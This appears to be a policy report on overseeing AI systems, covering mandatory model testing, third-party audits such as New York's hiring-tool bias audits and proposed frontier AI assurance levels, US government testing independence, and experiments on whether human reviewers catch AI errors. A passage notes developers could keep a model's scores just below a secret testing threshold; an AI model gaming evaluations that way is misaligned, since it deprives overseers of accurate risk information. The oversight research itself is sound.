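The June episode seems a good argument for mandatory testing with a defined power to delay a release. The government is already willing to stop a model, but developers and users don't know what would trigger an order or what would end it. A law could set a deadline for the decision and require officials to give reasons. Full licensing is harder to justify while tests are this unreliable, but the case for it will get stronger as models become more capable and developers can no longer argue that their models can't cause severe harm.

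Any of these systems would need many more evaluators. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing DeepMind's safety case for one risk from one model. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed similar reviews for four risks, the work would take 320 person-months, or about 27 people working full time for a year. These reviews would only check the developers' arguments, so somebody would still have to test the models.

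## Who audits AI systems, and what can auditors see?

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. How much the auditors learn will depend on what the companies let them inspect.

### Levels of access

Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Outside researchers usually have *black-box* access, so they see only inputs and outputs. Hired auditors have *grey-box* access, for instance to internal documents. The company's own teams have *white-box* access to the system's inner workings. Regulators may have grey-box or white-box access.

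A finer division shows what each kind of access would reveal about the tool that ranks job applicants:

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the reported selection rates and ratios add up | Whether the data behind them are complete or even real |
| Queries | Whether the tool scores otherwise identical résumés differently | How it treats real applicants; faults the auditor didn't think to test for |
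| Internal documents and logs | How many real applicants from each group it shortlisted, and at what cut-off | Why any gap arose; what the company didn't write down |
| Training data | Whether the past decisions it learned from were skewed, and who is missing | Whether the finished model picked up the pattern |
| Weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets | To some extent, what drives the scores; whether the tested version is the one in use | What recruiters do with the scores |
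| Staff | Who chose the cut-off, who raised concerns, and how recruiters use the ranking | Anything staff don't know or won't say |

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. Changing only the first name on matched profiles makes no difference, so an auditor who stopped there might clear the tool. The training data show that it learned from recruiters who marked down career breaks, and tests on the model confirm that it does the same. A data scientist then tells the auditor that the vendor knew before launch. An auditor with only query access could also have found the penalty, but only by thinking to vary career breaks.

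Companies often refuse deeper access. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains that they worry about commercial secrets, put other work first, or don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some also keep poor records. One technical solution is a secure environment where auditors can run tests without taking anything away. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

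Deeper access can also make auditors less free to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that frontier developers usually grant such access through private contracts and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Outside researchers with black-box access can publish everything they find, though they see less of the system.

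### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring tools and post the results. Few appear to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices about using a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the study provides little evidence about lower-paid work.

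The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this freedom to decide "unfettered discretion". Coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

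An employer may also use no such tool, be unaware of the law, or keep its audit private. Because outsiders can't distinguish these cases, they can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no minimum selection-rate ratio, but a low published ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, according to the study, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

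Enforcement has done little to change these incentives. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relies on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

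The audits that employers do post are often poor evidence. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find from the law's first 16 months. The rules let employers pool their data, so a posted audit may include little or no data from the employer that posted it. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits can't reveal anything about the tool.

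In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect selection rates. If the tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 104 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.87, and the sex of another 200 applicants is unknown. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 104 / 600 and the ratio would be 0.58. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.69. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, that share would be 28%.

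### Is a weak audit worse than none?

Critics worry that weak audits give false reassurance. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues also found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. The public version of that audit apparently left out the number of applicants in each group.

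A tool that passes a weak audit can be almost as likely to be biased as one that was never audited. Suppose 50 of 100 tools are biased, and the audit passes 45 of those and 48 of the 50 fair ones. Of the 93 tools that pass, 48% are biased, compared with 50% before the audit. A buyer who treats the pass as proof and skips its own test is worse off than one who never saw the audit and tested the tool itself.

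Neither study measured whether many buyers do this. The audits probably don't reassure job seekers much, because even trained students could rarely find them. The people most likely to be misled are employers choosing a tool and legislators who think they have dealt with the problem.

The first year gives little support to defenders' reply that audits improve with use, as auditors gain experience and others learn to spot bad work. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Almost all of the follow-ups used the same auditor and type of data as before, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period.

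But researchers could expose these weaknesses only because employers had to publish something, and the Comptroller's staff also worked from published audits. A weak audit is therefore probably better than none if it includes its counts and methods, since others can correct it, but an audit that gives only a pass may well be worse than none.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

New York requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that keeps reporting bad results may lose customers. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Employers can keep failed audits private, so outsiders can't tell whether this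 auditor has ever failed one.

*Assigned auditors* are the most direct remedy. A regulator would pick the auditor from a list, and companies would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and few are qualified to examine a frontier model.

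*Public funding* removes the dependence on the company but creates a dependence on government, which can cut the budget or interfere.

*Accreditation*, in which a recognised body confirms that an audit firm is competent and impartial, can exclude incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees auditors of American public companies. They also propose waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. Accredited auditors would still depend on their clients for future contracts, so they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

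Liability would make auditors pay for harm if they carelessly approve a dangerous system. This would give them a reason to report problems, but they might also narrow their conclusions so much that readers learn almost nothing from them. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

*Published methods* cost the least. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Fixed criteria would make it harder for auditors to skew results in a client's favor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives such criteria from the New York law, and requires auditors to check the company's governance and its own risk assessment before any impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues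 also recommend a public archive of all audits in a standard format, because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

For hiring tools, assigned auditors and a public archive look like the best combination. Auditors have less motive to please a client that didn't choose them, and the archive lets others catch those who are careless or biased anyway.

### The UK's plan for a profession

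The UK has concentrated on auditors' competence. Its roadmap uses the term *assurance*, which covers audits and other ways of checking whether an AI system can be trusted. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in this market in 2024, worth about £1 billion to the economy, but said the quality of their services was unclear. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills were issued by an organisation with official UK accreditation.

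The department compared three ways to raise quality:

- *Professional certification or registration* would show that individual auditors have the right skills.
- *Process certification* would give a quality mark to a method, such as a particular kind of bias audit.
- *Accreditation* would vouch for a whole firm.

It chose to start with people because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still being written. Certifying a method now might suggest agreement among experts that doesn't exist, and could make the method harder to update. Certification can also be slow, taking six months to a year on average under one international scheme for cybersecurity products.

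In June 2026 the UK government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists three main tasks for its initial one-year term: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and a map of the information they need to see. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these as the basis for a later certification scheme. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is separately developing accreditation for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. DSIT's roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

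This order makes sense because nobody can accredit auditors without first deciding what a good auditor does. But identifying the information auditors need doesn't give them a right to obtain it, and companies can still choose the most lenient auditor under a voluntary code.

### Testing an assurance method

Auditors also need methods that work for different systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed one that examines how an organisation built a system as well as the results. Outside assessors can use it from the first idea through to monitoring. It has four parts:

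1. A table of responsibilities shows who should do what at each stage.
2. An interview guide has questions for each group, from managers and developers to users and the people affected.
3. A scoring guide compares the organisation's work with best practice.
4. A report template sets out the findings and recommended improvements.

The researchers tried the method on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, can be used in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that it needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

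This is a feasibility test in which the researchers applied their own method, so it doesn't show that other assessors would find the same problems. The method also assumes that good processes lead to good systems, which the researchers did not test. Kim and colleagues want assessors to help fix the problems they find, but assessors who do so may find it harder to judge the repairs impartially.

### How sure can a frontier audit be?

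An auditor of a frontier developer has to examine the whole company, according to Brundage and colleagues, because a model can cause harm without ever being released. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- *AAL-1* is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI.
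- *AAL-2* gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- *AAL-3 and AAL-4* are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Even the best current audit therefore can't rule out serious deception by the company. The levels would make that limit clear, whereas an announcement that an auditor has reviewed a model could refer to almost any kind of review.

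The paper also proposes attaching conditions to each finding so that the finding lapses if the system changes too much. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated monitoring would track smaller changes.

The proposal has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if companies adopted the proposal. This possible gain is one more reason to settle who pays auditors before the market grows, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

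### Independence inside the US government

Government testers don't depend on developers for contracts, but they can come under political pressure. The US testing centre, previously called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

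The two officials spoke anonymously, and the story does not report that anyone has changed a test result. But the centre is in a weak position to resist political pressure. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, the head of its parent institute was acting as director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The new arrangement is more worrying without those reports, because outsiders can't check whether political pressure has affected the results.

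The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on AI risks from a council of advisers, and would ensure American leadership for the public's benefit. The statement does not address the concern about independence. Others make a better case for the change, arguing that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

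Under Executive Order 14409, developers voluntarily give the government early access to models that cross a classified threshold for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set that threshold and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. An outside assessor with security clearance could check the threshold while it stays secret from developers. That secrecy is plausibly justified, because developers who knew the threshold could keep a model's scores just below it.

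The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work. The federation admits that this would take extra time and money, but considers that manageable. It also wants published criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

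These research centres would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would select them and the NSA is part of that department. They could still catch technical errors. To guard against political pressure, the government would also need to publish the assessors' conclusions, without details that could help attackers.

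## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Canada requires a human to make the final decision when its government uses riskier AI systems. Colorado will let people ask for a human review of an adverse decision, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These rules depend on a reviewer noticing a wrong output, knowing better than the system, and acting on that knowledge.

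Some mistakes never reach a reviewer. A recruiter who reads only the résumés that a ranking tool shortlists, for example, won't find the good candidates it rejected. Most experiments test the easier task of judging an output the reviewer can see.

### Do reviewers notice a wrong output?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

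Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, and the experiment can't show whether radiologists would then check its suggestions more or less carefully.

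Reviewers trained in AI can still miss its mistakes, too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

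In one trial, physicians who received flawed AI suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three patients with wrong advice, the gap for those patients was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage.

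Explanations of an AI system's advice may not be enough to help reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Following biased advice in hiring

Bias can be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis because each decision may look reasonable by itself. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI system's bias. Its 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, received résumés for 16 jobs. Half were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

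In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Participants who didn't pick him had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often they chose both White candidates.

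Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with three kinds of simulated AI advice. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each racial group. Moderately biased advice copied the racial preferences of real language models or reversed them. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

| High-status jobs | Share of choices with a White majority |
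|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| Neutral AI | 49% |
| AI moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| AI severely favours White candidates | 90% |
| AI severely favours the other candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates at almost the same rate as the AI. When its bias was severe, they resisted a little but still followed its recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones.

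Wilson and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about AI in hiring, and neither this knowledge nor experience of hiring seemed to affect their choices. Participants' opinions of the AI's advice did matter, but the effect depended on the direction of the bias. People who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted severe bias when it matched common stereotypes, changing their choices by only 4% on average, but changed them by 49.3% when it went against stereotypes. This is a reason to test training that teaches people to recognise unfamiliar biases. It doesn't show that such training would work, because the analysis was exploratory and the study did not test any training in AI literacy.

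Before choosing, some participants took an *implicit association test*, which measures how closely people associate race with status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. Their choices were up to 13% less stereotypical than other participants' choices. The University of Washington announced that bias "dropped 13%", but the statistics don't support a claim that strong. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

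The 90% figure also may not apply to real hiring. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse worker, and participants had little else to base a choice on. They were not professional recruiters making real hires, and they had about a minute per qualified résumé. A recruiter who knows the job and sees a clearly better candidate might follow the AI less often. Still, the experiment shows that people without a strong preference of their own can pass on an AI's bias almost unchanged.

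### The European Commission's experiment with professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run for the European Commission, with 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

More than 500 members of the public had first played the part of applicants. The researchers measured their work by counting how many sums they could do in five minutes. They tested whether the applicants would repay a loan by lending them money that tripled in value and letting them decide how much to return. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

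One group of professionals had no AI. A second got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally often, but even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject useful advice because it comes from a machine.

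The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither gender, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

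The two experiments put reviewers in different positions, which may explain why their results on how closely people follow AI seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among nearly equal candidates, so the AI's recommendation could determine their choice. The Commission's professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand and saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had more reasons to depart from the advice. The two percentages also measure different things, since one counts racial majorities among three picks and the other counts choices within a pair.

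The more important finding for oversight is that people in neither experiment reliably picked out and rejected the discriminatory advice. A reviewer who ignores half of all advice, whether good or bad, corrects bias no more than one who accepts all of it.

### Do reviewers know better than the AI?

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI also has to be right often enough for the review to help. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical medical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and is supervised by doctors who would diagnose 80% correctly on their own.

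Suppose an AI is right for 90% of patients, a doctor is right for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right for 720, only the AI is right for 180, only the doctor is right for 80, and both are wrong for 20. The doctor has to decide whom to believe in the 260 cases where exactly one is right. Always believing the AI gives the right answer in 180 of those, or 69%. A doctor who chooses correctly less often than that makes the results worse than the AI's alone, though they may still be much better than the doctor's alone.

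*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with two tasks in which the same research team used equally accurate AIs. A later experiment with doctors gave a result similar to that of the first task.

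| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations showed a loss on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), a category that includes most oversight of decisions about people, and a gain on tasks such as writing or making images (*g* = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

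Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples.

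The dermatology figures in the table come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions, showed them an AI's answer with citations, and let them change their answers. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the AI helped them overall.

According to the published counts, only the AI was right in 171 cases, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110 of them. Only the physician was right in another 48 cases, and the physicians kept their answer in 31. Across these 219 disagreements, the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141, or 64%. Always siding with the AI would have given the right answer in 171, or 78%.

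Citations made this judgement harder. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. They apparently treated citations as a sign of reliability. This was sensible, because answers supported by their cited sources were more often correct, but it misled physicians when a source only appeared to support the AI.

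These physicians may have resisted bad advice better than many reviewers would, because they had to commit to an answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Chanda and colleagues had no separate control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about a question twice.

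A reviewer can still be useful when the AI is better on average. Averages count every mistake equally, and a doctor might accept a few more minor errors in exchange for catching one that would kill a patient. But organisations usually buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, and the experiments give the least reason to expect a reviewer to improve accuracy when it does.

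### Judges who overrule risk scores

Research on courts covers real decisions by experienced professionals who have full authority to disagree with a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found that judges often override the scores, and they found little sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges decreased over time.

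The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score, followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it.

Some overrides make decisions worse. In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using a machine-learning model instead of judges to decide whom to jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing some high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating some low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In Virginia, judges were more likely to depart from the tool's advice and impose a longer sentence when the convict was Black.

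Overruling a poor score can also be the right decision. The researchers who ran the trial of the Public Safety Assessment found that the assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions and were unnecessarily harsh, so a judge who followed them more closely would have done worse.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult, details that the researchers had to collect from case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to whether a defendant will cause trouble. The result is tentative because the study included so few judges, but it suggests that good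 overrides depend on useful information the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

### Recruiters who improved an AI's list

A field study gives more encouraging evidence about bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI recommended 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could look through the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and search by themselves. The system hid names, photographs and gender.

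The researchers calculated selection-rate ratios for women compared with men.

| Candidates | Ratio for women |
|---|---|
| AI's highest-ranked candidates | 0.70 |
| Candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| All candidates contacted after looking at the list | 0.85 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who skipped it | 0.81 |

The best evidence that recruiters corrected the AI is that the ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The rise is almost as large when comparing only the jobs where recruiters used the list, for which the AI's ratio was 0.71. Recruiters could not see anyone's gender, so they may have chosen people for qualifications that the AI undervalued, though the study can't confirm this.

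The ratio was higher for recruiters who used the list than for those who skipped it, but this is weaker evidence because recruiters chose when to use the AI. Their choice depended partly on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, and women's share of suitable candidates may differ between those jobs. Kaya and Bogers also compared women and men across the whole database, not only among people qualified for each job, and did not know who was eventually hired. Kaya works for Jobindex.

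Recruiters at Jobindex could find new candidates themselves as well as accept or reject recommendations. For each job, they viewed about 106 CVs, opened 24 and contacted 23, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to review five résumés. At Jobindex, the ratio was also closer to 1 among candidates whom recruiters had examined more closely, although the researchers did not test whether extra time caused the improvement.

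### Does human oversight protect bad systems?

In the 2022 article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people cannot do the checking that oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer concerns about a biased or inaccurate tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, instead of fixing the tool or deciding not to use it.

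Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If a caseworker approves a wrong output, the agency and the vendor can call it the caseworker's mistake, even though they chose the tool, set the workload and decided what the caseworker would see. The caseworker may have had two minutes to review the output and no way to find out that it was wrong.

Some evidence outside Green's work supports the first part of this argument. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate. This shows how a reviewer could create false confidence, but not how often agencies have adopted a bad system because a reviewer made it look safe.

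Defenders of human review say that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A person can also listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues do not want to remove people from hiring decisions, because people are flexible and can be held accountable. These are good reasons to keep a human involved, but an agency that relies on them should not also claim that the human will catch the system's mistakes.

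Some human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. In a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, cited in In-Mind, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in an American county were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. They had other information about the family and did not rely on the score alone. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, was designed to handle most cases without human review.

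Green's first claim therefore seems too broad, since judges, recruiters and child-welfare staff have all corrected some errors. It fits much better when reviewers see little beyond the AI's output or have only a few minutes. The argument about blame doesn't depend on reviewers failing every time, because an agency that chooses a tool is still responsible for the errors its reviewers miss.

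## What makes human review effective?

How many of an AI system's mistakes people catch depends partly on the kind of review an organisation sets up:

- *Approval of each case*: no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it.
- *Monitoring with power to intervene*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can correct or stop it.
- *Appeal after the decision*: a person re-examines a case only if somebody affected asks, as Colorado's law will allow.

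Having a person approve every decision covers every case but may leave little time for each. Appeals give reviewers more time per case but miss people who don't complain. Monitoring needs fewer staff, but people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision.

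Someone also has to look for patterns that can't be seen in any single case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors that can lower the scores, especially for people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager who sees a warning about a bad transcript can ignore that applicant's score. A technician compares scores across groups and can switch the software off, while a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

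### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the errors and wrongly reverse a share *f* of the right answers. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an office handles 2,000 cases a day with a system that is wrong in 5% of them, the system makes 100 errors a day. Reviewers who correct 40% of those errors but reverse 2% of the right answers fix 40 decisions and make 38 correct ones wrong. That leaves 98 errors, or 4.9%, only two fewer than without review. If they correct 80% of the errors and still reverse 2% of the right answers, 58 errors remain, or 2.9%.

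Review reduces errors only if *d* / *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong answers that reviewers reverse, and *f* is the share of right answers they reverse. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, reviewers must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At 5% they must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 1% more than 99 times. The formula counts all errors equally, so an office that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment should do the calculation separately for each.

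Five reviewers working eight hours without a break have 72 seconds for each of the 2,000 cases. If they read only the 400 cases about which the system is least certain, they have six minutes for each. Suppose those 400 include 60 of the 100 errors, and the extra time lets reviewers correct 80% of them while still reversing 2% of the right answers they read. About 59 errors would remain, including 40 in cases nobody reviewed. Reviewing all 2,000 cases with the same accuracy would leave about 58. The benefit of reading fewer cases depends on the system being uncertain when it is wrong.

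### What Article 14 asks for

The current text of the AI Act's oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what a high-risk system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
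- stop the system safely.

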